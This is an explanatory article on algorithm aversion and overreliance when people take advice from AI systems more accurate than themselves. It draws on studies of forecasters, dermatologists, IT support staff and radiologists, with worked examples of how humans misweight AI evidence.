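# Algorithm Aversion and Overreliance When the AI Is More Accurate Than the Person

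## Two complaints about people who work with an accurate AI

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment, often one's own, over that of a more accurate algorithm. Overreliance is the opposite problem, in which a person accepts wrong advice from an AI and ends up with a wrong answer. Both arise when an AI advises and a person decides. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with the AI's finding on the screen, or an admissions officer reads an application next to a statistical forecast of how the applicant will do. The person can accept the advice, move part of the way toward it, or reject it.

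Researchers took this arrangement from older work on advice between people, which calls the person who decides the judge and the person who advises the advisor. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), much of the research on reliance follows the same framework. In the typical experiment, the person records an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then records a final one. Comparing the person's two answers shows whether the advice changed anything. If the AI's finding is already on the screen when the person first looks, there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one.

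One complaint about people who work with a more accurate AI is that they ignore its advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, made the standard version of this complaint, which is that people should choose algorithms' forecasts because they are more accurate than human ones, but often don't. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarizes two recent randomized trials by Goh and colleagues that have added to the complaint. In one, access to the language model GPT-4 produced no statistically significant improvement in physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care and took longer over them, but did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Neither result proves that the doctors rejected good advice, since they may have asked the model the wrong questions.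 But if a doctor with an AI does no better than the AI alone, it is reasonable to question whether the doctor's involvement helps.

The opposite complaint is that people approve whatever the AI gives them. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described a warning sign to Knowable Magazine: a radiologist accepts the AI's result 99 times in a hundred when the AI is only 95% accurate. The AI is wrong in about five of those hundred cases and the radiologist rejects only one result, so at least four wrong results get through. At the extreme, the radiologist is rubber-stamping, or approving results without examining them, and a hospital that employs the radiologist to catch the AI's mistakes is paying for a check it doesn't get.

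Neither complaint mattered much when the machine was less accurate than the person. Ignoring it did little harm, and it made enough mistakes to keep people alert. That has changed. In October 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* covered a study in *Science* in which an AI system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 difficult cases. Ignoring a system that accurate leads to avoidable mistakes. Checking it is also harder, because people who have long used a highly reliable system become less alert to its rare errors.

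### Reliance and trust

Both complaints are about what people do. Researchers call this behavior reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the research and found that trust and reliance can differ. A person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice. Trust questionnaires are therefore poor evidence of how well people use advice.

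Behavior is easier to measure. One common measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the person's first one. A person who first estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

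Neither number measures whether people were right to change their answers. A person who switches to the AI's answer every time gets the maximum score, however accurate the AI is. Judging reliance requires knowing whether the person or the AI was right, and only 22 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis screened took this into account when measuring it. Twenty of those 22 used novices, so there is less evidence on professionals than the size of the field suggests.

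### Formulas against clinicians

The finding that a mechanical procedure can match or beat an expert is much older than modern AI. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces it to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They were also undecided about a sizable share of the men, while the count gave a prediction for every one.

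By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 such comparisons existed. "Clinical" here means that a person weighs the information in the head, and "statistical" means that a formula or table combines it. In every comparison the statistical method did at least as well. (Meehl had scored one of them for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie.)

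*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a larger test, a meta-analysis that pools earlier studies of predictions about health and human behavior. It found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The figures most favorable to formulas, 47% and 6%, match a tally of the same 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had already published, with 64 for the formula, 64 roughly equal and 8 for the clinician. Under every analysis, the formula roughly matched or beat the clinicians in most studies, and in a majority of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more.

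Almost half of that tally is ties. For many tasks, then, the old result was only that the formula did as well as the expert and usually cost less. The tally also compares clinicians with formulas, so it doesn't show what clinicians do when they are given the formula's answer, which is the subject of both complaints.

### What "more accurate" means

In these comparisons, accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference standard, which is the answer researchers treat as true for each case. The standard may be a biopsy result, a later outcome, an exam's answer key or the verdict of a panel of specialists.

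The standard can itself be tilted. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a psychiatric staff predicted how patients would respond, and a meeting of the therapy staff later judged how they had responded. Grove and Meehl infer that some of the expectations leaked into the verdicts and flattered the psychiatrists. (A 30-item scale beat them anyway, with 90% hits against 52% among the patients who went into remission.)

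The figure also depends on the cases used to measure it. The cases in the Microsoft study were highly unusual and confusing, so "twice as accurate" does not carry over to routine complaints such as sore throats. A single system's accuracy can also differ between two sets of questions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an AI assistant for dermatology that looks up sources and cites them. Running on the model GPT-5, CORA scored 93.0% on multiple-choice questions and 80.5% on open-ended questions drawn from case reports newer than the model's training data. The change of format accounts for some of that gap, perhaps most of it, but a figure for CORA's accuracy still needs to state which questions were used.

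An average accuracy can hide large differences within one set of cases. Kottler gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. The same tool could be right on 95% of scans overall, so a radiologist who relied on that figure when reading a blurred scan would greatly overestimate the tool's accuracy.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of similar cases from which one takes a probability. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. An actuary starts with the figure for white men aged 75. A damaged heart valve raises it, a daily five-mile walk lowers it, and an enlarged ventricle raises it again. Each detail puts Meehl in a different class, and each class has its own correct figure.

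An average is relevant to a single case, even though it can't predict the outcome with certainty. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one round or one with five. The odds matter even though there will be only one shot. Similarly, an AI's record of accuracy is a reason to expect it to be right this time, but that reason gets weaker as the person learns of ways this case differs from those in the record.

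### A thousand invented cases

Grove and Meehl also noticed that when the person and the formula give the same answer, their hit rates are identical. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the cases where they disagree. Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The person alone gets 800 right, and the AI gets 900.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
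| **Person right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Person wrong** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree in 780 cases (740 where both are right and 40 where both are wrong) and disagree in the other 220. The AI is right in 160 of those 220 cases, or 73%, and the person is right in 60.

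A person who always follows the AI gets 900 answers right, and a person who never does gets 800. Someone who could tell which answer was right in every disagreement would get 740 + 160 + 60 = 960. Choosing between the two answers can't fix the last 40 cases, because both answers are wrong and comparing them gives no warning.

The reason not to simply hand the job to the AI is the 60 cases in which only the person is right. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologists would still find some of the 5% the tool missed, because people and machines tend to miss different things.

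The table shows where both faults can occur. Underreliance is ending with a wrong answer after rejecting AI advice that was right. It can occur in the 160 cases where only the AI is right, and a person who keeps the first answer in all of them gets all 160 wrong. Overreliance is ending with a wrong answer after accepting AI advice that was wrong. It can occur in the 100 cases where the AI is wrong. In 60 of those, a person who accepts the advice gives up a right answer. In the other 40, the person was already wrong and the AI confirms the mistake.

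Authors disagree about whether those 40 cases are overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, count overreliance only when the person started with the right answer and dropped it. Raees and Papangelis define it as accepting incorrect advice, which includes all 100. The narrow count isolates the harm that the advice did, while the wide count also includes errors that a careful check might have caught. Both counts depend on how the case turned out, so they can include people who may have had good reason to follow a reliable adviser that made a rare mistake.

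A person can have both faults to some degree. If they adopt a share *a* of the right advice in the 160 cases and resist a share *r* of the wrong advice in the 60, they get 740 + 160*a* + 60*r* answers right. Tossing a coin in every disagreement gives 850 on average.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers with their sources, and could then change their own. CORA ran on a weaker model here, Llama-4 Scout. We can fill in the same four cells for the 736 decisions from the published counts: both were right in 473, only CORA in 171, only the physician in 48, and neither in 44. The physicians were right in 70.8% of cases alone and 82.6% with CORA's help. CORA's own answers were right in 87.5%, so the physicians would have done even better by accepting all of them. Choosing the right answer whenever either the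 physician or CORA had it would have given 94.0%.

The same group of doctors showed both faults. They failed to adopt right advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it, and they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. They therefore adopted 64.3% of the right advice and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice. Applied to the invented table, those rates give about 882 right answers, which is well above the person's total alone but below the AI's.

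The doctors were more likely to give up their own answer when CORA's sources seemed to them to support its answer. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they took its answer in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and in 17 of 50 without. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and in 23 of 25 without. The last two groups are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, apparent support went with less underreliance but more overreliance, which makes it an awkward cue to build into a product.

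Lay participants can have both faults too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, and did so when it was right in 20.8% of all trials. They therefore rejected about 28% of the right advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. When the display added explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input, the share of trials in which participants correctly followed or correctly overrode the AI rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The richer displays made participants accept more advice, which was enough to raise this share because the AI was usually right, but did not make them any better at telling right advice from wrong.

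## Algorithm aversion

In the strict sense, people show algorithm aversion only when they reject an algorithm that is more accurate than the human alternative. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers also use the term when nobody knows which is more accurate, and even when the human is. In those cases, preferring the human may not be a mistake.

Even the strict definition covers three different reasons for discounting an algorithm's advice. Some people may dislike machines and so give advice less weight when it comes from an algorithm. Others start out willing to use an algorithm but stop after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a person. Still others overrate their own judgment and would reject a colleague's advice just as readily. The remedies differ. Hiding that the advice came from an algorithm might help with dislike, but it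 would not help people who overrate themselves.

### Dropping an algorithm after it errs

The 2015 paper that named algorithm aversion is about people who lose faith in an algorithm after seeing its errors. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. For each of a series of real past applicants, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted the applicant's later success as a percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted this from the same facts.

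Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and their errors, a third made its own forecasts and saw both sets of errors, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then made a single choice about whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

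Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own errors. If about half of the participants chose the model overall, the published test statistics imply that people who saw both sets of forecasts chose it about 40 percentage points less often than people who saw none of the model's forecasts.

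The effect appeared again, with a smaller implied gap of around 15 points, in two online experiments in which 410 and 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half the participants'. In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Their own pride was not at stake, but seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it, by an implied 24 points or so.

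Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment. The paper's explanation is that people lose confidence in a model more readily than in a human after seeing errors. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

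Unrealistic expectations complicate that explanation. In the larger airline experiment, people who skipped the practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who saw both sets of forecasts expected 16 and 9, about half as many in each case. They still expected nearly twice as many perfect answers from the model as from themselves, but they were less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it err. A belief that the model was worse therefore can't fully explain their reluctance.

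### The same advice under two labels

To test whether people dislike machines, researchers need a different comparison, in which only the label on the advice changes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then guess again after seeing the advice "163 pounds". The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Some people read that the advice was an average of other people's guesses and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses, both of which were true.

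People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The difference was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of how one stranger would rate another as a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and her coauthors called this algorithm appreciation. When they showed the materials for the dating experiment to 119 researchers in their field, the researchers predicted, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

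The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues did not show participants how accurate the algorithm was. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen the model err either preferred it or were about evenly split, while aversion appeared among those who had.

The other difference is whose judgment people can choose instead of the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, none of whom saw any practice forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's, which seems to explain the 22-point gap.

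People can appreciate algorithms in this sense and still rely on them too little. In a further experiment, participants received either one random person's guess or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved their own estimates halfway toward the single guess or all the way to the algorithm's estimate. They moved about 24% of the way toward the single guess and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate.

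### Professionals and experience

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 laypeople with 70 professionals in US national security, who forecast more often at work. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Laypeople relied more on advice when it was labeled as an algorithm's, while the professionals relied little on advice under either label.

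This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when they thought the advice came from people. When they thought it came from an algorithm, laypeople moved further toward it and ended up more accurate than the professionals, who hardly moved. The result rests on only three events, though, and the advice on one of them was poor. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and governments did impose them. Since the professionals also discounted human advice, their behavior looks more like overconfidence than aversion to algorithms.

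Experience also makes people better at judging advice. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied both effects among support staff at a large Indian technology company. The staff fixed computer problems that colleagues reported in help tickets, using a library of more than 7,000 sets of instructions. Finding the right set could take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of each ticket with the library, listed the most likely sets and carried out whichever one the worker picked. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the staff this.

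About 150 workers each received eight tickets, four to resolve by hand and four with the tool. In most cases, both sets had the same four problems with small changes. Overall, workers resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% without it, but the tool's effect differed greatly by experience.

| Years of IT experience | Change in share of tickets resolved when using the tool |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 points |
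| More than 3, up to 6 | +16 points |
| More than 6, up to 9 | +20 points |
| More than 9 | −5 points (not statistically significant) |

When Allen and Choudhury counted only the tickets a worker was seeing for the first time, the gain for workers with three to six years of experience disappeared. The newest workers still did worse with the tool, and those with six to nine years of experience still did better.

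The newest and the most experienced workers both passed up correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. The newest tended to give up on tickets that took their peers longer to resolve, which suggests they couldn't tell whether the tool was right. The most experienced gave up on quick and slow tickets alike. In interviews, they said they would have to answer for the damage if they ran instructions "blindly" and an important server went down. This evidence about motives is weaker than the performance figures, because it compares different workers and nobody could assign experience at random.

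The senior workers' caution may also have been reasonable. The experiment scored an abandoned ticket as a failure, but in normal work someone would resolve it by hand later, whereas a wrong fix could disrupt the whole company. The staff as a whole sometimes trusted the tool too much as well as too little. They rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and accepted a wrong one on 6.2%, which was almost two-thirds of the tickets where the top suggestion was wrong.

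Being answerable for mistakes is only one of many motives for rejecting advice. Sunstein and Gaffe name five main causes of algorithm aversion:

- a desire for agency, meaning control over one's own decisions
- a moral or emotional objection to judgment by algorithms
- a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm doesn't
- ignorance of why algorithms perform well
- a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's

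Some of these are beliefs that may be false, and others are preferences. A traveler who plans a vacation without an app because they enjoy planning isn't misjudging the app's accuracy. The desire for control may also be easy to satisfy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

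### When the supervisor can't see who was right

People may also underuse a better machine because their work doesn't let them find out that it is better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this mathematically. In the model, a doctor examines a patient, sees a machine's recommendation for or against a biopsy, and decides whether to order one. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy is done, because it reveals whether the patient has the disease. Otherwise the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

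An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease. Working alone, the doctor would order a biopsy for 85% of the ill patients and 15% of the healthy ones. The machine is either better than the doctor (90% and 10%) or worse (80% and 20%), and the doctor doesn't know which. Assume that a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is at least 10%, and that the doctor and the machine make errors independently. The doctor then does best to follow the machine if it is more likely to be better than worse, and their own judgment otherwise.

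Say that the machine really is better, and that the doctor begins by following it. Among 1,000 patients, it recommends a biopsy for 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy. The doctor updates their opinion after each biopsy:

- If the patient is ill, the odds that the machine is the better type rise by a factor of 90/80, or 1.125.
- If the patient is healthy, the odds fall by a factor of 10/20, so they halve.

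With equal numbers of each, the doctor's confidence in the machine soon collapses, and the doctor goes back to their own judgment.

The doctor mistakenly learns nothing from the other 820 patients, for whom the machine recommended no biopsy. The better type of machine would clear 82% of patients and the worse type only 74%, so each cleared patient is weak evidence that the machine is the better type. Together, this evidence would more than outweigh the evidence from the false alarms.

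Once the doctor follows their own judgment again, they order biopsies for 220 of every 1,000 patients, including some whom the machine would have cleared. The results can therefore show that the machine was right to advise against a biopsy, as well as right to advise one. It is right for about 198 of the 220, so the doctor's confidence in it rises until they follow it again. Its false alarms then lower that confidence.

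De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough. For the error rates here, that means fewer than about 40% of patients have it, provided that the biopsy threshold still makes both opinions relevant. When the disease is more common, the doctor eventually settles on the machine if it is the better type. When more than about 60% of patients are ill, the danger is that the doctor may come to permanently trust a machine of the worse type.

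These theorems describe an idealized doctor, and real doctors may learn something from cases without a biopsy. But anyone who counted the idealized doctor's overrides would think the doctor was averse to algorithms, even though the doctor has no bias against machines. Following up the patients who had no biopsy would help such a doctor more than reassurance about algorithms would.

### The appeal of a perfect forecast

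Another explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Dietvorst and Bharti found this pattern in the nine studies of *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which had 4,820 participants. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

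People may prefer a less accurate forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, suppose an algorithm is always off by 5, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. The person's average error is 6, so the algorithm is more accurate. But if people's displeasure equals the square root of the error, their average displeasure is 2.24 with the algorithm and 1.73 with the person, so they will choose the person.

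According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bharti worked, participants paid more for a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other studies, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. On tasks with more unavoidable uncertainty, the algorithm was perfect less often and participants were more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

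Whether it is a mistake to prefer an erratic forecaster depends on the consequences of errors. The choice makes sense in a contest that rewards only exact answers, but not for a warehouse that loses money on every unsold unit. People's preference for whichever forecaster seems more likely to be exactly right also doesn't explain every case of aversion. In the larger 2015 airline experiment, every group rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, yet many people bet on themselves.

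People may instead be comparing the algorithm with a performance goal. Chicago Booth describes another study in which participants learned that an algorithm didn't usually meet their goal and stayed with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people use human judgment by default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough to replace it, when they should ask whether it is better.

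### When a low acceptance rate is evidence of aversion

A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself show aversion, because some advice should be rejected. In the invented table of 1,000 cases, a person who could always tell which answer was right would reject the AI's answer in 60 of the 220 disagreements. If a question has two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the AI lowers accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than half of the overrides.

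Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people still override newer AI systems too often. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians kept their own answer and only one of the physician and the AI was right, it was the AI 66% of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 68% of the trials in which participants overrode it.

People may lower accuracy by overriding an AI even if they don't prefer human judgment. An override is evidence of that preference only if the person had a fair chance to learn that the AI was more accurate on cases of this kind. Neither the doctor in the biopsy model nor the support staff, who never heard the 90% figure, had that chance. And if a wrong fix would do ten times as much harm as a delay, a worker may be choosing well by rejecting a suggestion that is 90% likely to be right.

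If neither ignorance nor cost explains the overrides, they are good evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense. To find out which kind, researchers need to compare how people respond to algorithmic and human advice. They can present the algorithm's advice as a colleague's. If people then accept it more often, they are discounting the algorithm because it is an algorithm. If they reject it just as often, they are probably overrating themselves. To detect a double standard about mistakes, researchers can show people the same error from an algorithm and from a person, then measure how much less often people accept later advice from each. The 2026 override figures include neither comparison, so they are evidence that people underuse current AI but not that they dislike it.

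## How radiologists underweight an accurate AI

Counting overrides shows whether people accept an AI's advice, but not how far the advice should have moved them. That depends on how much evidence the advice contains and how much of it the person has already taken into account. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated both in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. (The paper first appeared in 2023, and its latest revision is from August 2026.)

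The radiologists are unlikely to have underweighted the AI out of ignorance of its record. Their instructions described earlier research in which the AI performed at or near expert level. Each radiologist also received 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

### The chest X-ray experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present. If they did not rule it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results are about two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

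Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether a radiologist also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which made four conditions. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history gave radiologists evidence that the AI lacked. For example, a cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

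To see how the AI changes a radiologist's estimate, researchers need that radiologist's estimates for the same X-ray with and without the AI. The difficulty is that people may remember an X-ray they have already read. The experiment therefore combined three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays once, 15 in each condition. Memory couldn't interfere, but nobody read the same X-ray both with and without the AI.
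- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. They couldn't have remembered the AI's predictions during the unassisted reading, but a second look might have helped in itself.

The two-week gaps between sessions seem to have kept earlier AI predictions from influencing later readings. Radiologists moved toward an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

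Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, provided the reference standard. They read every case with its clinical history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of real findings that a reader catches against the rate of false alarms, at every possible cutoff for calling a finding present. The AUC is the chance that the reader assigns a higher probability to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because only the ranking matters, halving all of the AI's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged.

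The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that optimally combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, better than 86% of them. Radiologists therefore knew something useful that the AI didn't, though the possible gain over the AI alone was modest.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

Without the AI, the radiologists' estimates differed from its predictions by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing the predictions reduced that gap by 4 points but made no statistically significant difference to how far the estimates were from the reference standard. That distance, counting a present finding as 100% and an absent one as 0%, averaged about 23 points when radiologists had neither the AI nor the clinical history. The history reduced it by about 0.9 points. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

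This average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Very high probabilities were too rare for a firm result. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but it harmed those who would otherwise have been confident that a finding was absent.

An ideal reasoner would not become less accurate on average after seeing an uncertain prediction, because they could ignore it. So the radiologists must have been combining the evidence incorrectly. They lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, and those were the cases in which it helped most clearly. This doesn't fit the explanation that fear of liability made them willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

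### The weights on two pieces of evidence

To identify the mistake, the researchers used an equation for how a radiologist updates an estimate:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

- **Own odds** are the radiologist's estimate before seeing the AI's prediction, expressed as odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.
- **The AI's likelihood ratio** measures the strength of its evidence. It is how many times more likely the AI is to give this particular prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.
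- ***b*** is the weight on the AI's evidence.
- ***d*** is the weight on the radiologist's own evidence.
- **Final odds** are the radiologist's estimate after seeing the AI's prediction.

When both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence can have its own weight.

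Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. Automation bias is the reverse, with *b* larger than *d*.

Signal dependence neglect is a mistake about the likelihood ratio itself. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray will often react to the same cloudy area, so the correct ratio compares only cases that look the same to the radiologist. Among X-rays with a similar cloudy area, the AI may give a high probability almost as often when the finding is absent as when it is present. The ratio is then close to 1, and the AI's high probability is very weak evidence. A radiologist with signal dependence neglect uses the much higher ratio for X-rays in general, and so counts the cloudy area twice.

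In the version of the equation that fit the data best, radiologists made both mistakes. They treated the AI's evidence as separate from their own and gave it too little weight (*b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88). A prediction that would have multiplied the odds by 6 at full weight multiplied them by only about 1.6.

### When more weight on the AI makes things worse

An invented case shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist studies the X-ray and the history and estimates a probability of 20%, which is correct given that evidence. The AI predicts 40%, but only because of a cloudy area the radiologist has already taken into account. The prediction adds no information, so the correct estimate is still 20%.

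A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will compare it with the base rate. The AI's 40% is odds of 2/3 and the base rate of 10% is odds of 1/9, so the likelihood ratio appears to be 6. The result then depends on the weights:

| How the radiologist updates | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the AI adds nothing | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 20% |
| Treats the evidence as separate, with the estimated weights | 0.25^0.88 × 6^0.26 ≈ 0.47 | 32% |
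| Treats the evidence as separate, with full weight on both | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |

The radiologist with the estimated weights is 12 points too high. If they were persuaded to give the AI its full weight but kept the weight on their own evidence at 0.88, their estimate would rise to 64%, which is 44 points too high. Here, automation neglect reduces the error from double counting.

Now suppose that the AI's 40% comes from a faint pattern the radiologist missed, and that it is separate evidence. The correct answer is then 60%, but the same radiologist stops at 32%, which is much too low. Raising *b* to 0.5 would produce an estimate of 42% in both cases, which is closer to the correct answer in this case but further from it in the previous one. General advice to rely more on the AI therefore can't fix both errors. The radiologist needs to know what the AI's estimate is based on, which they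 can't learn from the probability alone.

Double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is again 10%, but the radiologist sees a suspicious cloudy area and estimates 50%, while the AI predicts 15%. Because 15% is above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise the estimate, to 53% with the estimated weights. But if the AI usually gives much higher probabilities to X-rays that look this suspicious and really have the finding, its 15% is a reason to lower the estimate.

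### How strong the evidence for the two mistakes is

Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI did harm. A radiologist who underweights the AI but makes no other mistake moves in the right direction and stops too soon, so their final estimate lies between their first one and the ideal one. If the final estimate crosses the threshold for recommending treatment, the ideal one does too, so any change in the decision is for the better. (Strictly, the proof requires *d* to equal 1, and its estimated value, 0.88, is only close.) Double counting, by contrast, can change a decision for the worse.

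As a further test, Agarwal and colleagues estimated both the correct update for each reading and the update that would follow from treating the AI's evidence as separate from the radiologist's own. They then sorted the readings by how the two updates compared and looked at what happened when the radiologists saw the AI's prediction.

| Update if the AI's evidence were separate | Share of readings | Change in distance from the standard with the AI |
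|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than correct | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, larger than correct | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Radiologists became much more accurate in a quarter of the readings and somewhat less accurate in the rest. Weighted by their shares of the readings, the three changes almost cancel out, which is why average accuracy barely changed. The model with both mistakes correctly predicts the direction of the change in every row but understates its size. A model with only automation neglect wrongly predicts a large improvement in the bottom row.

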